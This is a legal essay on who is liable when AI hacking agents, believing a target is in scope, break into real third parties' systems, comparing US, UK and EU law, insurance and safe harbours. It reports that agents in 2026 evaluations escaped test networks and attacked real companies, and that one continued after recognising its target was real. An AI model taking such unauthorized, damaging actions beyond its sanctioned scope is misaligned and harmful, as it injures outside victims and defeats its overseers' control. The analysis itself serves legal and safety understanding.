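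Anthropic might also be liable for Irregular's negligence. A company normally isn't liable for the negligence of an independent contractor it hires, but courts make an exception for work that is dangerous without special precautions. The exception keeps companies from escaping liability by contracting out dangerous work. Running a hacking agent where it might reach the internet fits the exception fairly well, though no court appears to have applied it to an AI test.

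### What can the victim collect?

Suppose a break-in costs the victim $1 million, and the jury puts 60% of the fault on the laboratory and 40% on its contractor. If both can pay, the victim gets the full amount, but if one can't, how much the victim gets depends on state law.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any one defendant, who can then recover the others' shares through a claim called contribution. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common compromise in which a defendant can be made to pay the full amount only if its share of the fault passes a threshold, often 50% or 51%.

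| Rule | Victim collects if the contractor can't pay | Victim collects if the laboratory can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1 million, all from the laboratory | $1 million, all from the contractor |
| Joint and several liability above 51% fault | $1 million, all from the laboratory | $400,000 |

A right to contribution is worth only as much as the other defendant can pay. If the laboratory pays the victim $1 million and the contractor has only $100,000 left, the laboratory ends up $900,000 out of pocket. Joint and several liability therefore moves the risk that one defendant can't pay from the victim to the solvent defendant. California keeps that rule for economic losses, such as repair bills, but not for non-economic ones, such as distress. Since a hacked company's losses are almost all economic, a company suing there could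 usually collect everything from the laboratory.

The defendants may also blame the victim. According to Anthropic, its models got in by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and a jury might think a careful company would have had stronger ones. Suppose the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the victim, 48% to the laboratory and 32% to the contractor, which can't pay. Most states would deduct the victim's 20% from the $1 million in damages, leaving $800,000. The victim could collect all of that from the laboratory under joint and several liability, but only $480,000 under several liability. Some states would divide the contractor's unpaid $320,000 between the laboratory and the victim in proportion to their fault, which gives the victim about $706,000. In the few states that keep the old rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing.

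Jurors may want to blame the AI too. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 Americans short accounts of accidents involving generative AI, including one about lost business data, and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Among the participants who passed a comprehension check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked for new percentages.

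At least some of the AI's share of the blame often went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. This happened in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. Many of these participants had scaled up everyone's share, and allowing for that lowers the figure to 27%. One participant, who had put 10% on the victim and 15% on the AI, raised the victim's share to 25% in the second round and lowered the deployer's. On a $1 million loss, the extra 15 points would cost the victim $150,000.

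The participants worked alone from brief summaries, whereas a real jury hears evidence and deliberates. Still, the result suggests that a defendant may gain from talking about what "the AI decided". Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI jointly and severally liable. That would protect a victim when jurors shift blame to a user with no money, but it would do less when they shift blame to the victim, because courts still deduct the victim's share.

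### Who pays in the end: contracts and insurance

The developer and deployer may have agreed in advance who pays. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the division between them is largely a matter of contract, since both are usually companies that can negotiate.

An indemnity clause is a promise to cover another party's losses. If the contractor had promised to cover any loss arising from its test environment, the laboratory could recover its whole $1 million instead of only the contractor's 40%. But courts tend to read such clauses narrowly, and usually require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. The contract may also cap the contractor's liability, perhaps at the $250,000 it earned from the work. These terms don't reduce what the victim can claim, because the victim never signed the contract.

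Whether a defendant can pay often depends on insurance, and cover became less certain in 2026. Most businesses carry a commercial general liability policy, which covers claims for injury and property damage. In January, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording for these policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that form CG 40 47 removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes it only for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Its text, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", including code.

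That definition plainly covers Claude, and whether the agent thought it had permission makes no difference. The harder disputes will be about the phrase "arising out of". If an engineer reads an agent's mistaken summary and then deletes a customer's account herself, her employer and its insurer could reasonably disagree about whether the exclusion applies.

The exclusion may take away less coverage for a hacking victim's losses than it seems to. The standard policy already says that electronic data is not tangible property, so an insurer could often refuse to pay for lost records even without the exclusion. Fenwick, a law firm, compares the change to what happened with hacking losses, which general policies covered by default until insurers excluded them and sold separate cyber policies.

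Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to clarify their policies so far. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that QBE still covers an ordinary cyber incident that AI sets off. Coverage is less certain for losses without a break-in. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, says the harder cases are those with "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use". Brackett's case fits that description because the agent deleted the records with access the software company had given it. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event.

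Insurers also have little history to base prices on, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. One model's fault could also cause losses at many companies at once. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, saw the same danger but argued that insurance should be compulsory for some uses of AI, much as it is for drivers. A compulsory policy would help a victim when the defendant has no money, but only if it didn't exclude the accident.

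### A government evaluator opens the connection on purpose

AISI's mistake was that it didn't expect the models to use the internet against real people. It can't claim that it thought the connection was closed.

That mistake would still be a good defense to a charge that requires intent. A negligence claim would depend on whether AISI's expectation was reasonable. AISI's best argument is that allowing internet access had a public benefit, because a test without it may understate what an attacker could do with a model.

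The timing weakens AISI's position, because its agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. AISI also says that it used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the precaution was known and practical. It describes internet access and disabled filters as common practice in tests of advanced models, but common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

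Anthropic might share the fault if Mythos 5 had harmed someone. Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July and had identified the PyPI attack by the next day, before AISI's agents went wrong. A victim would want to know whether Anthropic had warned AISI that the same model had just attacked real systems. But AISI would probably bear most of the fault, because it chose the connection, set no limits on its use and had no monitoring built for the test.

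Proving fault might not be enough to get compensation. Sovereign immunity prevents people from suing a government unless the law makes an exception. In American courts, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign governments, and AISI is part of the British government. The Act makes an exception for property damage in the United States, but courts have read that exception narrowly. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland said that Ethiopia's government had infected his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed his claim because part of the wrong had happened abroad.

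Another exception covers commercial activity, which courts identify by the kind of activity rather than its purpose. Private contractors such as Irregular sell hacking tests, so a victim could argue that AISI was doing the same kind of work. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument for a safety test by a government institute.

An American government evaluator would have a different defence. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve discretion and weigh questions of policy. Balancing the realism of a test against the risk to outsiders looks like such a decision. The government could not use this defence if an employee had ignored a binding order to disconnect the machines, because the employee would have had no discretion. Evidence that the evaluator made the choice deliberately can therefore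 help prove negligence while also strengthening the government's claim to immunity.

Immunity also affects the other defendants. Suppose a jury assigns 70% of the fault for a $1 million loss to a government institute and 30% to the developer. If the institute is immune, the victim collects $300,000 under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the developer may have to pay the full $1 million and be unable to recover the institute's share. Nguyen and colleagues note that Utah spreads an immune party's fault among the others only if it is under 40%, so the institute's 70% share would be too large for that rule to apply.

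### A user gives the agent the wrong target

Suppose a security consultancy uses an agent to test its clients' networks. A consultant mistypes one digit of a client's server address, and the resulting address belongs to a chain of garden centres. The agent breaks in as instructed and takes the chain's ordering system offline.

The agent wrongly believed it had permission, but it had only adopted the consultant's belief, so her mistake is the one that counts. Her mistake might defeat a charge under the CFAA, but it would not defeat a trespass claim, just as the Illinois hunters' mistake did not defeat the claim against them. She was probably negligent too, since checking an address takes seconds.

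Because the consultant is human, the ordinary rule on employers applies, and the consultancy must pay for her share of the fault as well as its own. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The combined 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, so the employer became liable for the whole loss. If an outside customer using the consultancy's agent had typed the address, the consultancy wouldn't automatically take on the customer's fault, and the garden chain might find that the customer had no money.

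Alston & Bird sort such cases by how closely the user directed the agent. They were writing about criminal liability, but their three scenarios also help to divide civil liability. In a directed hack, the user deliberately sends the agent to break in and uses it as a tool. The consultant also chose the target, but she didn't know it was the wrong one.

When a user gives an agent a vague instruction, the agent may choose an unlawful way to carry it out. Axios reports that an Australian man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Alston & Bird would ask whether the unauthorized access was a foreseeable result of the instruction, given what the user knew the agent could do. That is a sensible test for negligence. A user who asks for a place in a class has little reason to expect hacking, while the company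 that built the agent knows much more about how it tends to behave. Most of the fault would therefore lie with the developer, or with whoever deployed the agent without limits.

Mukherjee and Chang reach a similar result for agents that start other agents to do part of a task. They argue that if the developer's design hides from the user what those other agents do, the user's failure to step in can't excuse the developer. A malicious prompt, by contrast, may shift most of the blame to the user, although a developer whose tool was too easy to misuse could still be partly liable.

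The third scenario is unforeseen conduct. Suppose the consultant types the right address, but the agent leaves the client's network and attacks a stranger's. Alston & Bird think intent would be difficult to prove unless someone had ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or given the agent too much access. Each of these facts also indicates who should pay. For example, the consultancy would be responsible for the access it granted, and the developer for ignoring reports of similar attacks.

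### Should whoever created the false belief bear the loss?

It seems fair for the consultancy to pay for the wrong address. Its consultant could have checked the address far more easily than the developer, and making the consultancy pay gives it a reason to require a second check.

As a general rule, though, holding evaluators liable only for false statements would make it safer for them to write nothing than to write a scope that might contain an error. AISI told its agents nothing false about the network, but it didn't set limits either.

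The rule would also excuse a developer whose model had good reason to notice the mistake. Suppose the agent caused $200,000 of damage while breaking into the garden chain's server, then opened a customer list that showed it was on the wrong server. It carried on because the address was in its instructions, and did another $800,000 of damage. Opus 4.7 likewise carried on after recognising that its target was real.

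Courts can separate damage that has different causes. The consultancy alone would owe the first $200,000. Both companies contributed to the remaining $800,000. If a jury divided that equally, the consultancy would owe $600,000 in total and the developer $400,000.

The developer would object that customers pay for an agent that does what they tell it, and that an agent questioning every address would be useless. That objection is fair for an ordinary address but much weaker once the agent has read the stranger's name. The developer's share should also depend on what it told its customers. If it had warned them that the agent often misses such signs and advised them to block all other addresses, the consultancy would deserve more of the blame. The developer would deserve more if its own tests had revealed the problem and it hadn't told them.

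The party that created the false belief should bear any loss that occurs before the point where a careful agent would have stopped. The developer should share any loss after that. In the Claude tests, this would mainly help Irregular, because Anthropic was both the developer and an evaluator and would be responsible for both the models' failure to stop and the prompt.

### What would count as evidence of care?

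A written scope should name the permitted systems, rule out all others, and record who approved it. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly said what was in and out of scope. But reminders about scope soon lost much of their effect on Mythos 5, so a careful evaluator would also enforce the same limits in the network.

Verifying isolation means trying to reach the internet from the test machines before the agent starts, and keeping a record of the result. A contractor's assurance that the machines are offline is weaker evidence, as the Claude tests showed.

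Live monitoring requires someone with the power to stop the run. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. The quick shutdown is good evidence that AISI responded carefully, but weaker evidence that it supervised the runs carefully, because the agents' misconduct had begun three days earlier.

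The law firm Alston & Bird recommends logging an agent's instructions, permissions, actions and alerts, keeping records of who authorized a test, and rehearsing what to do if an agent goes wrong. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, warns that keeping records isn't a safeguard unless someone checks them. In the Claude incidents, the transcripts recorded what happened, but no one looked at them until months later. Lowenstein Sandler also advises companies to require their suppliers to report any incident that starts on a supplier's systems and spreads to the company's own.

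Each new incident will make these precautions look more basic. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* adds that Google disclosed that its Gemini models hacked three companies during testing in May. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops a victim from using later fixes to prove earlier negligence, so a company that improves its tests after an accident needn't worry much that the improvement will count against it.

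### Can a safe harbour bind the victim?

A safe harbour promises legal protection to people who follow certain rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours one for independent researchers who test AI models, and notes that more than 350 researchers and advocates called for one in a March 2024 open letter. HackerOne, a company that pays outsiders to find security flaws, launched a framework in January 2026 that companies can adopt for good-faith tests of their AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

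A company that adopts such a framework can give up only its own claims against a researcher. If Anthropic promised not to sue a tester, and the tester's agent broke into the garden chain's server, the chain could still sue. It would be in the same position as the Iowa sheriff's county, which had never signed the testers' letter.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a different kind of protection, for AI companies themselves. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly and corrects it could receive immunity or a lower penalty, except in serious or bad-faith cases. This would weaken the incentive to stay silent about an agent's break-ins, but much less so if victims could still sue, because disclosure would still expose the company to their claims.

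disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven states and found no safe harbour for security research in any of them. The group, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, wants each bill to include a clause stating that developers needn't block such research on systems the user is authorized to test. It acknowledges that this clause would not protect a laboratory against third parties.

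A safe harbour may also fail to protect a tester who made an honest mistake. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter, describes a Latvian proposal under which protection depends partly on whether the test overburdened the system or threatened its availability. A careful researcher could lose protection because a fragile system crashed, and an agent's sincere belief that the system was simulated wouldn't restore that protection.

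Only a statute could take away a stranger's right to sue, and only Congress could remove a claim under the CFAA, because it is federal law. Congress has limited victims' claims before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, but it also requires reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a common pool for victims. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978. A similar law for AI tests that had the cap without the pool would leave companies like the one whose systems Opus 4.7 entered to cover losses from experiments they didn't know about.

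## Would the answer differ in the United Kingdom and the European Union?

No American court appears to have decided whether an honest but mistaken belief in permission defeats a hacking charge under the CFAA. Under the British statute, such a belief defeats the charge. EU law also tends to favour the defendant, but it lets member states decide what counts as intent. The civil rules are changing faster than the criminal ones, because a new EU directive on defective products covers software from December 2026.

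### The Computer Misuse Act and the word "knows"

Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person "knows at the time" that it is. The maximum sentence is two years. *Computer misuse offences* (Ormerod and Laird, 2021), a textbook chapter on English law, explains that someone who believes she has permission cannot know that she lacks it, even if her belief is unreasonable. The Crown Prosecution Service likewise tells prosecutors in its *Computer Misuse Act* guidance that "mere recklessness is not sufficient".

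So the security consultant who mistyped a client's address and took down a garden-centre chain's ordering system would have a good defence to this charge in England. Under the CFAA, she would first have to persuade a court that "intentionally" applies to the lack of permission.

She would lose the English defence if she suspected the address was wrong and didn't check because she preferred not to know. Ormerod and Laird would treat that as knowledge, though they think a passing thought that she might be exceeding her authority isn't enough. Their test for wilful blindness seems slightly harder on defendants than the US Supreme Court's, which requires more than suspicion.

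Under section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access is unauthorized if the person isn't entitled to control that kind of access and has no consent from anybody who is. As in the United States, an evaluator can't authorize an attack on a stranger's server by writing a prompt.

A mistake about who is entitled to consent can still defeat the charge, although it is partly a mistake about the law. In *R v Smith* (1974), a tenant leaving his flat tore up floorboards that he had installed but that legally belonged to his landlord. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for criminal damage because he had honestly thought they were his. By the same reasoning, testers who relied on a letter from the courts when they hacked an English council's server would not be guilty if they honestly thought the courts controlled the server.

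### How far does permission go?

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that permission to access one piece of data isn't permission to access other data of the same kind. The ruling came in an extradition case about an American Express credit analyst in Florida. SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999), a report from a society for technology lawyers, describes how she opened accounts that she hadn't been instructed to work on. Her accomplices used the account details to forge credit cards.

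The analyst's computer let her open those accounts, so only her instructions made the access unauthorized. So in Britain a written rule can limit access without a technical barrier, a point that *Van Buren* left open. If an evaluator tells a human tester to attack machines A and B, and she knowingly attacks machine C, she has no authority to access it. The CPS reads the decision as protecting employees whose employer hasn't clearly defined the limits of their access. That reading would help a tester whose employer never wrote down a scope.

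The Lords also discussed *DPP v Bignell* (1998), in which two police officers asked a computer operator to look up police records for private purposes. The operator didn't know the purposes were private and had authority to answer officers' requests, so the Lords thought it possible that nobody had committed the offence. A user who lies to an AI agent couldn't rely on that reasoning. The operator had permission to use the police computer, but an agent told that a real hospital is simulated has no permission from the hospital.

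Owners can also consent without saying so. In the High Court case *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), a 16-year-old who had been dismissed from his job used a program to send the company about 5 million emails. His lawyers argued that a mail server is there to receive emails, so the company had consented to each one. Mr Justice Jack compared the company to a householder, who consents to visitors walking up the path but not to having the letter box choked with rubbish. Lord Justice Keene added that leaving a server open doesn't imply consent to overwhelming it. An English court would probably also find that a veterinary clinic that left its database open hadn't consented to an agent erasing the appointments.

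The High Court sent the case back because the prosecution still had to prove that Lennon knew he lacked consent. Jack suggested asking what answer Lennon would have expected if he had requested permission first. The question is also useful for an AI agent, since Opus 4.7 answered, when researchers asked, that nobody had authorized it to enter a real company's system. But it doesn't help much in a case against the people who ran the test, because they had never thought about the company and so had no expectation about what its owner would say.

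### Daniel Cuthbert and the charity website

On New Year's Eve 2004, Daniel Cuthbert, a security tester working for the bank ABN Amro, gave £30 to an appeal for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami. He got no confirmation and feared that the website was a fraud set up to collect card details. He tested it by altering the web address to see whether he could get into directories closed to visitors. He could not, and he thought no more about it, but the attempt had set off an alarm.

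A London court convicted him under section 1 in October 2005. The court fined him £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs, and he lost his job, according to Pinsent Masons' *'Regrettable' conviction under Computer Misuse Act*. District Judge Quentin Purdy expressed "some considerable regret" but said, "Unauthorised access, however praiseworthy the motives, is an offence."

Cuthbert's suspicion that the website was fake didn't amount to a belief that he had permission. He could honestly think a fraudster ran the site and still know that its owner hadn't agreed to strangers probing it. The attempt's failure made no difference, because section 1 requires only an intent to secure access.

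His case is therefore weak authority against somebody who thinks a server is part of an exercise, because that person believes its owner has agreed to the attack. It is stronger authority against somebody who knows a system belongs to a stranger but thinks breaking in is justified. Ormerod and Laird describe a similar Court of Appeal decision, *Coltman* (2018), in which an NHS employee had passed a confidential file to a news agency. The court held that the Act has no public-interest defence.

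Cuthbert also damaged his credibility by first telling the police that a proxy server at the bank had caused the activity, which wasn't true. In SCL's *Computer Misuse Prosecutions*, Peter Sommer, the defence's expert witness, writes that this partly influenced the decision to prosecute and that the judge remarked on it. A company that gives the police a mistaken first account of what its agent did could face the same suspicion, even if it later corrects the account.

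### Is there a gap for reckless testing?

Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers people who impair a computer or its data, and carries up to ten years in prison. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the defendant must know that the act is unauthorized. The same is true of section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015 for serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security.

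In Brackett's case, the engineer may have been reckless about deleting a customer's records, and the software company hadn't authorized her to delete them. But she thought they were the company's own test data, so she didn't know the deletion was unauthorized and committed no offence under section 3.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya published *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), which examines whether Britain could prosecute a similar attack. The firm doubts that section 1 would apply, because nobody appears to have intended unauthorized access. It sees a potential gap in the law where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. The gap looks real, and most of what went wrong in the AI Security Institute's test would also fall into it.

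Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act punishes anyone who supplies a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit a computer-misuse offence, so it could apply to a developer that sells a hacking agent to criminals. But it doesn't cover an agent that breaks in by accident when no person knows the access is unauthorized, because nobody has committed the underlying offence. The Crown Prosecution Service also says that merely suspecting how buyers will use a tool isn't enough.

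An engineer who learns that the access is unauthorized while the agent is running might still be criminally liable under English law. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and did nothing about it once he knew. A prosecutor could argue the same about an engineer who starts a test in good faith, sees that the agent is inside a real company's server, and leaves it running. However, no court appears to have applied *Miller* to section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which requires the person to know that the access is unauthorized when they cause the computer to act.

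The Law Commission discussed AI liability in its 2025 paper but deliberately proposed no reforms. The Commission says a future project might consider civil or criminal liability for what AI systems do. It also raises the "potentially radical" option of giving AI systems legal personality, but doubts that current systems are advanced enough to justify it. Legal personality alone wouldn't fill this gap, because an AI defendant that honestly thought it had permission would lack the knowledge that section 1 requires.

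### Would a defence for researchers help?

The British government's promised reform would protect security researchers rather than punish reckless testing. Computer Weekly reported that security minister Dan Jarvis said in December 2025 that the government was considering a statutory defence for people who find and share vulnerabilities. In February 2026, an opposition amendment, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), would have required ministers to review the need for such a defence. In the King's Speech in May, the government announced plans to amend the Computer Misuse Act, which it intends to do through its National Security Bill.

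In The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, people briefed on the plans said that month that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability. Researchers would also have to be British nationals and hold a UK Cyber Security Council accreditation, which about 300 people had. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, and no such defence appears to have become law by early December.

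On those terms, the defence would not protect the evaluators in the 2026 incidents, because their agents went far beyond scanning. It might not cover an accredited researcher who used an agent for a simple scan either, because researchers would have to do the work personally. The Record reports that the plans hadn't addressed AI agents.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports a government amendment of 19 October to a separate cyber-security bill, aimed at understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. Later regulations will set out the details, after consultation with industry.

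### "Intentionally and without right" in Europe

A treaty and a directive set the minimum for hacking laws across most of the EU. The Budapest Convention of 2001, a Council of Europe treaty that Britain and the United States have joined, requires countries to criminalize intentional access to a computer "without right". Directive 2013/40/EU imposes similar rules on every EU member except Denmark. It defines "without right" as conduct that the owner or another right holder hasn't authorized, or that national law doesn't permit.

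According to its preamble, the directive doesn't impose criminal liability on people who act without criminal intent, such as someone who doesn't know that access was unauthorized. But the directive sets only a minimum, so a member state could also punish careless intrusions.

Neither text defines "intentionally", and the convention's drafters chose to leave its meaning to national law. Under German law, a person can intend a result that she thinks is only possible, if she accepts that it may happen. Suppose an engineer testing an AI agent suspects that the test network is open, realises that the agent may enter strangers' computers, and starts it anyway because she doesn't care. In England she probably lacks the knowledge that section 1 requires, but a German court might find that she acted with intent. If she trusted, even foolishly, that nothing would go wrong, under German law that would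 normally be negligence, which isn't enough for the German hacking offence.

German law also treats mistakes of law more harshly than mistakes of fact. A mistake about the facts excludes intent, but a mistake about whether the conduct is wrongful is a full excuse only if the person couldn't have avoided the mistake. A tester who thinks a real server is a mock one therefore has a better defence than one who knows whose server it is but misunderstands who may authorize the attack.

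France punishes people who knowingly stay in a computer system without authorization, as well as those who enter it that way. In 2012, the blogger Olivier Laurelli found thousands of documents from the French food-safety agency through a Google search. A fault had left them open to the public, so the courts acquitted him of unlawful entry. But he admitted that he had browsed to the site's home page and seen that it asked for a password, so he was convicted of knowingly remaining in the system and of taking the documents. France's highest criminal court upheld the conviction in 2015. A human tester who honestly entered the wrong server and carried on after recognising the owner's name could be guilty for the same reason.

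The EU rules on access are also narrower than Britain's because the directive requires countries to criminalize access only where the intruder gets past a security measure, and lets them exempt minor cases. An agent that reads an open database may therefore commit no access offence in some countries. Deleting the data could still be an offence, because the directive's offence of data interference doesn't require a security barrier.

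The directive also makes companies liable when poor supervision allows somebody under their authority to commit one of these offences for the company's benefit. Because a person must have committed the offence, a laboratory probably wouldn't be liable under this rule merely for supervising its AI agent poorly.

### Suing in Europe from December 2026

Unlike the CFAA, the Computer Misuse Act doesn't give hacking victims a right to sue. English courts have also refused to treat purely electronic records as property that someone can convert, so Brackett couldn't rely on the claim that New York's highest court accepted in *Thyroff*. It would have to sue under its contract or prove negligence.

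The EU is making product liability claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault.

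Suppose a family's AI assistant mistakes a folder of holiday photographs named "test shots" for placeholder files and deletes it. The family could claim the cost of restoring the photographs if the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect. As in an American design claim, the assistant's sincere belief would be no defence. If the technical evidence is too complex for the family to prove its case, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the family shows is likely. A developer can usually argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that will be harder after the disclosures of 2026.

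Brackett would get nothing under the directive. Only people can claim, not companies, and the directive excludes data that the victim uses for professional purposes. Claims by the businesses that the agents entered in 2026 would fail for the same reason. A developer can also avoid liability by showing that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which would rule out claims over many private tests.

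Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which derives from the older EU rules and was written for physical goods. The Law Commission is reviewing that regime, and Freshfields expects emerging technologies to be one of the review's main subjects.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who must prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases let them presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. A hacked company must therefore rely on each country's ordinary negligence law.

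The AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI, contains little that applies to tests like those of 2026. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, partly to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A hacking exercise that reaches the internet through a configuration error probably doesn't fit that definition. Even the British institute's testing, with its deliberately open internet connection, fits it poorly, because the institute was measuring what the models could do.

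Where the Act does regulate real-world tests of high-risk systems, a company needs an approved plan and must be able to reverse the system's decisions. It remains liable for any damage, as do companies in the Act's regulatory sandboxes, where they develop AI under an authority's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith can avoid fines under the Act, but anyone it harms can still sue.

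The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the EU market to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025 and do not depend on what an agent believed about its target.

The table shows whether an honest but unreasonable belief in permission excuses the person who holds it.

| System | Hacking charge | Civil claim |
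|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably, but no court appears to have decided | No for trespass or negligence; probably yes in a CFAA suit |
| United Kingdom | Yes, unless the person was wilfully blind | No for negligence |
| European Union | Usually, but national law defines intent and may treat mistakes of law more strictly | No under the Product Liability Directive; national law governs negligence, where carelessness is usually enough |
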